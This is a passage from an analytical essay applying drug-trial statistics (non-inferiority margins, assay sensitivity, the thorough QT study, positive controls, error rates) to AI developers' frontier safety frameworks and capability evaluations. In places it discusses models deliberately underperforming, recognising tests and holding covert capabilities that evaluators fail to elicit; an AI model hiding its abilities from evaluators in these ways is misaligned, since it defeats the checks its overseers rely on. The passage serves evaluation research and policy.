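Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) creates the buffer with a second, lower threshold. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm through a particular route. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each level, designed to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If AI progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. The April 2026 version adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability.

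When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. There is a good case for this, since the threshold is only a warning and may be too sensitive. But it also means changing the threshold after seeing whether a model has reached it, which would make a margin worthless in a drug trial. Google could avoid this problem by applying the new threshold only to later models and publishing the reason for the change.

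A model that reaches none of Google's levels is acceptable for further development and release. If a model reaches one, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether other public models have similar abilities with few safeguards. Google acknowledges that such assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI also sets its High and Critical levels mostly in words. When it restricted Astra in August, it resolved doubt in favor of safety, and Anthropic's earlier policy explicitly required Anthropic to do the same. When Anthropic released Opus 4, that policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one.

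The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Instead of setting fixed tests, the recommendations ask developers for a strong argument that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold for automated AI research applies if Anthropic determines that a model or the pace of progress has met it, and uncertainty alone does not trigger it.

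The policy defines the number for that threshold in more detail than any other. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate, or two years' worth of progress in one. The baseline is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

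In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

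A non-inferiority test would have settled what to do in July. With an estimate of 1.97 and a margin of 2, almost any properly calculated confidence interval would extend past the margin, so Anthropic could not have ruled out the acceleration. It would have had to act as though the threshold had been reached, whether or not anyone agreed that it had.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of research and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the one to investors was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

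Allowing expected progress to trigger a threshold works like a safety buffer. Measures of progress lag behind the research that produces it, so a company that waits for the measurements may act too late. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic also did not state how much acceleration it expects, or when. Withholding a forecast matters less when a company concludes that it has crossed a threshold, since it has little reason to exaggerate, but nobody should accept a company's conclusion that it is safely below a threshold if that conclusion rests on an unpublished forecast.

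The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a statistical margin. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also justify their criteria for accepting a risk and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. These allowances cover capability growth and much of the measurement problem, but the Code does not set the size of the margin or an error rate, so a company could comply with a lenient margin or a strict one.

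*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, but those versions still define tolerable risk mainly with words like "significantly" and "acceptable".

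### Numbers built on guesses

The main objection to numerical thresholds is that they make guesses look precise. In the invented example, changing one input produced margins from 1.01-fold to 101-fold, so a company could choose inputs to justify almost any margin. Anthropic raised a related worry when it stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, saying that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

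These reasons justify revising numbers but only weakly support dropping them. A company that decides whether a model "significantly" helps attackers has to make the same guesses about attackers, success rates and harm, but it makes them privately and often after seeing the results. When Anthropic judged an uplift of 2.53 too close to the line and 1.70 far enough away, critics could examine the decision because the company had published its threshold of 2.8. They could not have done so with a threshold of "significant uplift". Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Without one, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

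A margin can be useful even when nobody has derived it. The FDA never explained its margins for diabetes drugs, but every company could plan its trials around them, and a committee could later debate in public whether to keep them.

The critics are right that a calculation based on estimates of attackers and deaths cannot show that the margin should be 2.8 rather than 2.5 or 3. It is sensible to use the calculation to find a plausible range and choose a figure towards the strict end of it. It is also sensible to keep that figure, even if a model fails to meet it, until there is new evidence about one of the inputs, such as intelligence about how many groups are seeking biological weapons.

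Sometimes the margin will be too small for any feasible uplift trial to test. If a successful attack might kill ten million people on average, the margin in the example is 1.01, and no company could recruit enough people to show that a model's uplift is below 1%. The developer should then admit that a trial cannot meet the standard, as the European Medicines Agency recommends for drugs. It should either apply the safeguards without waiting for a trial or make a different kind of argument, such as that the model fails at a step no attacker can avoid.

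Different experts should set different inputs to the margin. Biosecurity specialists can best judge how often attackers would succeed without AI, and intelligence agencies know most about how many attackers there are. Governments already do some of this work. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, sharing only high-level results with the company because the details are secret.

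The tolerable amount of harm is a different kind of input because expertise cannot settle it. Most of the people who might die in an attack have not agreed to the risk, while the company earns money from a wider margin. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They send their decision to the board and an independent trust, both of which must approve it if the case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. These checks are better than none, but drug companies need a regulator's agreement on their margins, and there is no good reason to exempt AI companies from the same requirement.

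Anthropic largely agrees. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, and for countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. A regulator could set the tolerable harm and the error rate, which need not change with every model, and leave the choice of tests to people who know the models. A company might object that a regulator would be too slow, since Anthropic changed its own definition of accelerated progress twice within five months, but those changes concerned how to measure progress.

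Until a regulator does this, companies can publish the figures themselves before a trial begins. Anthropic keeps some biological thresholds secret, and publishing which steps stop most attackers could be dangerous. That danger is not a reason to withhold the number of additional deaths a company is prepared to tolerate.

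## Whether the test could have detected the capability

A well-chosen margin offers no protection if the test could not have revealed the capability. Such a test lacks what drug statisticians call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a specified size if one exists.

When a superiority trial finds that patients recover more often on a drug than on a placebo, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference, a property called assay sensitivity. A successful non-inferiority trial doesn't provide this evidence, because it shows only that two groups had similar outcomes. The FDA has warned in its regulations since 1985 that such a result can mean "that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective."

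Suppose an established antidepressant normally raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%. A company tests a new drug against it but mistakenly recruits people whom neither drug can help, so 30% recover in both groups. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 4 percentage points. The new drug therefore passes a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin, even if it has no effect on anyone. Recruiting more people like these would only narrow the interval around a misleading difference of zero.

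An uplift trial has the same weakness. If people with the model do no better than people with only the internet, the model may be useless, or the tasks may be so hard that no help would have mattered. Suppose 2 of 200 people succeed in each group. The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 2 points, so the model passes with a margin of 5 points. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.14 to 7, so the model fails with any sensible margin. Stating the margin as a ratio rather than a difference therefore gives some protection against tasks that are too hard. This matters in practice, since only nine of the 153 people in the trial by Hong and colleagues succeeded.

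### Evidence from outside the trial

The FDA accepts that nobody can prove assay sensitivity in a trial without a placebo group. It looks instead for three things: past trials in which the comparator regularly beat a placebo, close similarity between those trials and the new one (the constancy assumption), and good conduct of the new trial.

Many common conditions lack a record of trials reliably detecting effective drugs. Even well-designed trials of treatments for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so a non-inferiority trial in these conditions may not show whether a new drug works. The problem also affects trials that count deaths. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after heart attacks, only a few showed a significant improvement in survival or another benefit to the heart.

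Computer-based studies of AI have repeatedly detected uplift, including the large effects that Zhang and colleagues found, so a well-run one that found none would be informative. Laboratory trials have no such record. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Romero-Severson and colleagues found a significant effect on their main outcome, and nobody has shown that a trial of this kind can detect help that certainly exists. Until somebody shows this, a laboratory trial in which the AI group does no better is weak evidence for clearing a model, even if the trial's interval is narrow.

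### Why careless trials favour clearance

In a non-inferiority trial, anything that makes the groups look more alike favours the company. Groups look more alike when participants ignore the help they were assigned, and the FDA also lists loose entry criteria, poor measurement and high dropout as causes.

Poor measurement alone can make a model pass when it should fail. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% succeed with only the internet, but the graders get one result in five wrong, at random. They will record successes for 44% of the model group (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) and 32% of the internet group. The measured uplift is then 12 points instead of the true 20, and with enough participants the model will pass with a margin of 15. Dropout can also reduce the measured uplift. If 30% of each group leaves at random and the researchers count them as failures, the success rates become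 28% and 14%, an uplift of 14 points, which is also below the margin.

Researchers usually guard against bias with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they followed the instructions. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, but participants who didn't follow the instructions can dilute the difference between groups. That dilution makes the analysis cautious in a superiority trial, but the FDA warns that it can lead to a false pass in a non-inferiority trial.

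Analysing only the people who followed the instructions can introduce its own bias, as with the participants who attended at least 35 sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A developer should therefore report both this analysis and one of all participants, and clear the model only if it passes both. Bad grading could still distort both results in the same way, and the FDA notes that researchers usually cannot correct for poor study quality afterwards.

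### The thorough QT study

Some drug trials include a check of whether they can detect the effect being studied. The best example is the study companies run to find out whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. This study is also the closest medical model for clearing an AI system.

The QT interval is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to fire and recharge, as measured on an electrical trace of the heartbeat. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes and sometimes cause sudden death. Several drugs have left the market for this reason. Torsade is too rare to count in most trials, so researchers measure the QT interval as a surrogate.

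ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, describes the "thorough QT study" that most new drugs need. Healthy volunteers receive, in separate groups or one after another:

- a placebo
- the new drug at its normal dose
- the new drug at a much higher dose, if this is safe
- a positive control, a treatment known to lengthen the QT interval, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin.

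The high dose covers patients whose blood contains unusually large amounts of the drug, for example because another medicine stops their body from breaking it down. Posture, meals and the time of day also change the QT interval, so researchers take several recordings and correct them for heart rate. The people who read the recordings do not know which treatment each volunteer received. At each time point, researchers compare the average QT interval on the drug with the average on placebo, and judge the drug by the largest difference.

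The drug passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade. ICH chose the 10-millisecond limit to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no greater than about 5 milliseconds.

The pass counts only if the study also detected the positive control. According to ICH (2022), the lower end of the control's one-sided 95% interval must be above zero, and the study must show that it could have detected an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A control whose interval has a lower end above 5 milliseconds can show this, and so can a weaker control with an average effect close to 5 milliseconds. A control with a very large effect may not, because a study that detects an effect of 30 milliseconds might still miss one of 5. In that case,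 researchers can check whether the study detected the control at hours when its effect was smaller.

The control's effect must also have about its usual size and timing. Suppose a new drug and moxifloxacin both lengthen the interval by 12 milliseconds, but a faulty way of reading the recordings shrinks every effect to 40% of its true size. Both effects will appear to be 4.8 milliseconds. With a standard error of 2.5, the upper end for the new drug is 8.9, so it seems to pass. The lower end for moxifloxacin is 0.7, which is above zero, so the study has detected its effect. The fault is noticeable only when moxifloxacin's measured effect is compared with its usual effect, typically 10 to 14 milliseconds.

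ICH does not require a positive control if a company has good data at a high enough exposure, commonly twice the highest level that patients are likely to reach. A study with neither the control nor the high exposure can support a weaker claim, that a true effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely, if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 10.

A company whose drug fails the study can still develop it, but it generally has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. Similarly, a developer that cannot clear a model has to add safeguards.

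### What can hide a model's ability

Most of this design applies to an uplift trial, with the internet group in place of the placebo group and the model in place of the new drug. AI evaluations usually lack the high dose and the positive control, even though AI models have more ways than drugs to look harmless when they are not.

The most common reason a test misses a capability is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work.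 The model's score rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

A confidence interval does not account for an error like this. If a model succeeds in 5 of 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval ends at about 11%, and the developer could clear the model against a ceiling of 20%. But the interval reflects only chance variation in attempts made with that scaffolding.

Refusals can also hide an ability. If a model refuses 70% of requests and completes half of the tasks it accepts, its measured success rate is 15%, again below the ceiling. An attacker who gets around the refusals has a model that succeeds half the time. Developers should test a version that does not refuse, or at least count refusals separately from failures.

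A model without a debugger or web access may fail at a task it could do with them, and a model that fails when given two hours might succeed if an attacker left it running for a week. Tasks that nearly everyone fails can hide real help from the model, as in the example with two successes per group. A model may also underperform on purpose.

Developers could reduce most of these problems by copying the high dose, giving the model more help than an attacker is likely to arrange, such as extra training on similar tasks, expert-written hints, better tools and many more attempts. If the model still fails, its ability is some distance below the danger line. The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Researchers can measure a drug's concentration in the blood and confirm that they have doubled it, but elicitation has no unit, so a developer can't claim to have tested at twice an attacker's level. It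 can only list the help it gave the model and explain why attackers would have less.

### Positive controls for AI

A positive control for an AI evaluation is a model, or some other source of help, that is known to have the effect. Testers put it through the same procedure as the model they want to clear. If the control also shows no effect, the procedure is at fault and its result can't be used to clear the model.

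The simplest control is an existing model with a proven ability. For example, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical cyber capability, it gained a control for later cyber tests. If a new testing team cannot get Astra to break into a hardened target, the team's failure with another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the capability.

There may be no such model for biology. A developer can make one by training a copy of the model under test on worked solutions to similar tasks. Training it on real weapons tasks would create the dangerous capability the test is meant to find, so this makes sense only for harmless substitutes, such as engineering bacteria to produce proinsulin.

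Uplift trials can instead add a third group, alongside the internet group and the model group, whose novices get the internet and an experienced biologist to consult. If these novices did no better than the internet group, the trial probably could not have detected useful help of any kind. Such a group would have made a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues much easier to interpret.

The expert should not be too helpful. With a margin of 15 percentage points, an expert who raises the success rate from 20% to 90% shows only that the trial can detect a very large effect. A better control would limit the expert to, say, a few written answers a week, so that the success rate rises to about 35%. Researchers would need pilot studies to find the right amount of help, because nobody has established the usual effect of a biologist on call, as decades of studies have for moxifloxacin. The control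 can also fail by chance. With 100 people per group and a one-sided 5% error rate, a trial would miss a rise from 20% to 35% a little over 20% of the time.

A cheaper check is to have a skilled person attempt the tasks with the same tools and time limit. This reveals broken tasks, like the one with a missing instruction in the study by Zhang and colleagues. But the person's success shows only that a task is possible, and the testers' prompts and scaffolding might still be too poor for a capable model to complete it.

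Testers should also not know which model is the control. ICH considers this blinding unnecessary in a QT study if the staff follow the same procedures for every treatment and the people who read the recordings don't know who took which treatment. In expert probing, however, the testers' persistence is part of the procedure. Testers who know that a model can find the flaw will probably keep trying longer, so the control will succeed more often than an equally capable model whose ability is in doubt.

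### How much a failed attempt proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to turn the result of a positive control into a measure of evidence. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.) The calculation uses two rates:

- *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure produces a harmful result if the model is dangerous.
- *q*₀ is the chance that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable.

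If the procedure fails in *n* independent attempts, the evidence that the model is acceptable, in bits, is

*n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

Each bit of evidence that a model is acceptable halves the odds that it is dangerous. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, an attempt fails 10% of the time on a dangerous model and 90% of the time on an acceptable one. A single failed attempt is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable, so it provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. If the chance of danger was 50% before the attempt, it is 10% afterward.

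Now suppose *q*₁ is still 0.9 but *q*₀ is 0.85. This could happen if the graders count almost any plausible-looking plan as dangerous. A failed attempt is then only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, and five failed attempts together provide 2.92 bits, less than the single attempt in the previous example. In both examples, an attempt with a dangerous model succeeds 90% of the time, so a developer that reports only this rate leaves out *q*₀, which readers also need to interpret a failed attempt.

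The formula requires independent attempts. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one attempt. A second attempt has to start over, with a different expert or at least without using anything learned in the first. Treating the hundred prompts as a hundred attempts would make the evidence look up to a hundred times stronger than it is.

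Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Measuring *q*₀ would require a model known to be acceptable. If testers can't find one, they can put an upper limit on *q*₀, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

A few runs of the control are not enough to estimate *q*₁ precisely. If the procedure succeeds against it in 9 of 10 attempts, the estimate of *q*₁ is 0.9, but the 95% interval starts at about 0.55. At that value, with *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed attempt provides about 1 bit instead of 3.17.

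More attempts cannot make up for a method that doesn't work at all. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the testers' scaffolding could never bring out the capability, and that an acceptable model never produces a harmful result. A dangerous model then has at least a 20% chance of passing, however many attempts the testers make. A pass therefore provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the developer initially saw a 50% chance that the model was dangerous, a pass could lower that to no less than about 17%. After a few failed attempts to elicit the capability, the developer would learn more from changing the method than from repeating it.

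### When the control differs from the model

The main objection to positive controls is that they may not resemble the model under test. A model trained on worked solutions may show its ability on the first simple prompt, while another model with the same ability may need a prompt nobody has thought of. Kaur acknowledges that estimating *q*₁ from a control assumes the model under test reacts to the procedure in the same way, and that the estimate will be too high if it doesn't.

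The table shows the effect of such an error, assuming that *q*₀ is 0.1 and that the chance of danger was 50% before a single failed attempt.

| True *q*₁ for the model under test | Evidence from one failed attempt | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1.58 bits | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 bits | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 bits | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 50% |

If the procedure succeeds against the control 90% of the time but would succeed against an equally dangerous new model only 30% of the time, the developer will report a 10% chance of danger when it should report 44%.

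If a new drug belongs to a class known to lengthen the QT interval, ICH recommends that the company consider a control from the same class. For an AI model, the counterpart would be a control from the same family, with similar training. A developer could also use several dissimilar controls, because a procedure that succeeds against all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

The control is still worth including despite this objection. If it fails, that shows conclusively that the procedure can miss a capability that exists, whether or not the control resembles the model. A success is weaker evidence, but without the control a developer has to guess *q*₁ entirely.

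Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more generally that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do. Further training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model might always reveal more. If they are right, no control could turn a model's failure on a test into an upper bound on its ability.

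They are right about a model's full potential. But for misuse, they accept that evaluators have to consider only the abilities that people can bring out, so evaluators only need to be better at elicitation than attackers. Evaluators have advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, and a state may be as skilled as the evaluators. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a model is below the threshold for amateurs using a well-guarded service, but it would need much stronger evidence to claim this for a foreign intelligence agency with a stolen copy.

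This defence does not work for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among its limitations, it listed that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believed and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

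METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this was their best guess and rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

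That last doubt is about assay sensitivity. If Anthropic's methods would have given much the same results with a more dangerous model, the results are hardly evidence of safety. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it does not show that the methods would have failed. But Anthropic claims that the risk is low, so it should show that its methods could have revealed a higher one.

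### When the tests are too easy

Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, but those limits are becoming hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's August report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper bound quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with the 38 tasks.

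An upper bound on a model's capability requires tasks that the model fails but a dangerous model would pass. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks available, testers learn that it is at least that capable, but little about how much more capable it is. A positive control does not help in this case, because it will also do well.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen, such as choosing poor measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task. The judgement may well be correct, but it has no error rate, and anyone who distrusts the trends or Anthropic has no test result to rely on instead.

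Tests that are too easy cause false alarms when the threshold is a fixed ceiling on the success rate, because even a harmless model scores above it, but they cause false clearances when a new model is compared with an earlier one. If both models answer 98% of 500 questions correctly, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 2 percentage points. The new model then passes with a margin of 5 points, even if it would do much better on harder questions. A developer should first check that the test leaves room for a stronger model to score higher, for instance by confirming that a model known to be more capable does so.

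Harder tasks solve the problem only for a while. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would pass 100 hours in about seven months and reach roughly 270 hours in a year. If developers want people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, one attempt at a 270-hour task would take a specialist nearly seven working weeks.

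## Confidence levels, multiple tests and repeated testing

Even a test that can reveal a capability will sometimes miss it by chance, and somebody has to decide how often to accept this. Drug companies rarely set their own error rate. According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), companies that use conventional statistics almost always design their trials to have a one-sided false positive rate of at most 2.5%. This is half the traditional two-sided 5%, because only one of the two possible errors, mistaking a useless drug for a useful one, leads to a wrong approval. The limit protects future patients from drugs that don't work, but it is a convention, not a figure calculated from the harm that a useless drug does.

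In a rule-out test, the 2.5% is the chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the threshold. Suppose the margin is 15 percentage points and the trial's standard error is 5 points. The developer clears the model if the measured uplift is below 15 − 1.96 × 5 = 5.2 points.

| True uplift | Chance that the model is cleared |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.15% |
| 15 points (the margin) | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 17% |
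| 5 points | 52% |
| None | 85% |

The 2.5% is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes, which differs from the share of cleared models that are dangerous. Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 50 are exactly at the threshold and 50 are harmless, and each harmless model has an 80% chance of passing. On average, they will clear 1.25 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, so about 3% of the cleared models will be dangerous. If 90 of the 100 models are at the threshold, they will clear an average of 2.25 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, so about 22% will be dangerous. The public cares about this share, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many of the tested models were dangerous, as well as the test's error rates.

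### Deriving the rate from costs

Kaur gives a rule that includes such an estimate. It needs two inputs:

- The loss ratio *L* is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one unnecessarily.
- The prior odds *O* are the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous.

A developer who wants to minimise the expected cost should release the model only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/*L*. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most

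1/(*L* × *O*).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, this is 0.01. The result has to be at least 100 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, and the chance of danger then falls from 50% to about 1%. In one of Kaur's examples, a dangerous model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, so the developer would need 915 prompts with no harmful responses.

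The rule can also be turned into an error rate. Take an uplift trial with a false clearance rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model. The margin must then be 2.8 standard errors above zero. If the measured uplift is *x* standard errors above zero, the likelihood ratio between a model at the margin and a harmless one is approximately

exp(2.8*x* − 3.92).

A model that only just passes has *x* = 0.84 and a likelihood ratio of 0.21. This result is only about five times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous, so a 50% prior probability of danger falls to 17%. For the ratio to reach 0.01, the people with the model would have to do slightly worse than the people without it. The table shows what the rule implies for this trial with the same 50% prior.

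| Loss ratio | False clearance rate | Chance of clearing a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 14% |

The conventional rate therefore fits a loss ratio of only about 5. That seems far too low when a false clearance could contribute to a pandemic and a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards. The best rate also depends on trial size. With four times as many participants and a loss ratio of 100, the rule gives a false clearance rate of about 0.015% and still clears a harmless model 98% of the time. A company with more data should use some of the extra precision to lower its false clearance rate below 2.5%.

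Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made a similar calculation for drug approval. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from each of the two errors, then looked for the error rate with the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By these estimates, the standard 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

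Applied to AI, the same reasoning usually favours a stricter rate, but the two errors harm different groups. In pancreatic cancer, both errors harm patients, who may take a useless drug or miss a good one. With an AI model, a false alarm mostly harms the company and its legitimate users, while a false clearance endangers people who may never use the model.

A stricter error rate also reduces only the errors due to chance. Suppose, as before, a one-in-five chance that the testers' methods could never bring out the capability. Lowering the error rate from 2.5% to 0.1% then reduces the overall chance of clearing a dangerous model from 22% to 20%. A developer in this position should spend money on better elicitation before spending any on a stricter confidence level.

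### The objection that the inputs are contested

Nobody can measure the prior odds that a new model is dangerous, and people will disagree about the loss ratio. A company might assume a 10% chance of danger and a loss ratio of 10, while a critic might assume a 50% chance and a loss ratio of 1,000. In the trial above, the company's assumptions imply a false clearance rate of 7.5%, and the critic's imply 0.006%. A company that may choose its own assumptions can therefore justify almost any rate.

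*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) answers a similar complaint about drug trials. FDA treats a prior as information available before the study, while critics often treat it as a subjective belief. Researchers using conventional methods also rely on such information, for instance to choose a sample size. This is a good answer when the information comes from earlier trials of the same drug, as it did for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection. It is much weaker for a new AI model, since there may be no comparable record of which models turned out to be dangerous.

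FDA offers companies three ways to set the standard for success in a Bayesian trial. They can adjust it so that the conventional error rate still holds, they can judge directly whether the remaining chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough, or they can minimise an expected loss that counts the harm from approving a bad drug and from rejecting a good one. Whichever they choose, FDA expects them to specify and justify the prior in advance. It also suggests that they calculate how the trial would perform under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

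The conventional error rate has one advantage, since a developer cannot loosen it by claiming to have been confident in the model before testing. But keeping 2.5% still implies a loss ratio of about 5, or about 43 for someone who saw only a 10% chance of danger, and leaves that ratio unstated. A regulator that sets the tolerable harm could also weigh the losses once for each kind of harm and hold every company to the resulting error rate. Until a regulator does this, a company can publish its loss ratio and prior odds, and show whether the model would still pass with a critic's figures.

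### When the model must pass every test

Developers test for several dangerous capabilities, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* compares this to rain: if the chance is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one day is close to 20%. Researchers often respond by making each test stricter, but whether they should depends on how they combine the results.

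Suppose a company clears a model only if separate tests rule out dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and automated research. If the model is dangerous in cyberattacks, the company can clear it by mistake only if the model falsely passes the cyber test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring the model to pass three more tests cannot raise that probability, so the company can run all four tests at the 2.5% level without correcting for multiple tests.

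Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning it has at least one of the capabilities (the union). The company rejects this hypothesis only if the model passes every test (the intersection). Trials of Alzheimer's drugs have often worked this way, with companies having to show improvement in both mental abilities and daily life.

Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has a 66% chance of passing all four. With ten tests, the chance falls to 35%. For a harmless model to have a 90% chance of passing all four, each test needs about 97% power.

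Clearing a model that passes only most of its tests is a serious mistake if each test covers a separate danger. If a model is dangerous in one of five areas, harmless in the other four, and has a 90% chance of passing each of the four harmless tests, a rule that requires three passes out of five would clear it about 95% of the time. A majority rule is easier to defend when all the tests measure a single broad ability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 could not yet automate AI research partly because it was well below the thresholds "on most evaluations", all of which sampled research and engineering work.

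### When one pass is enough

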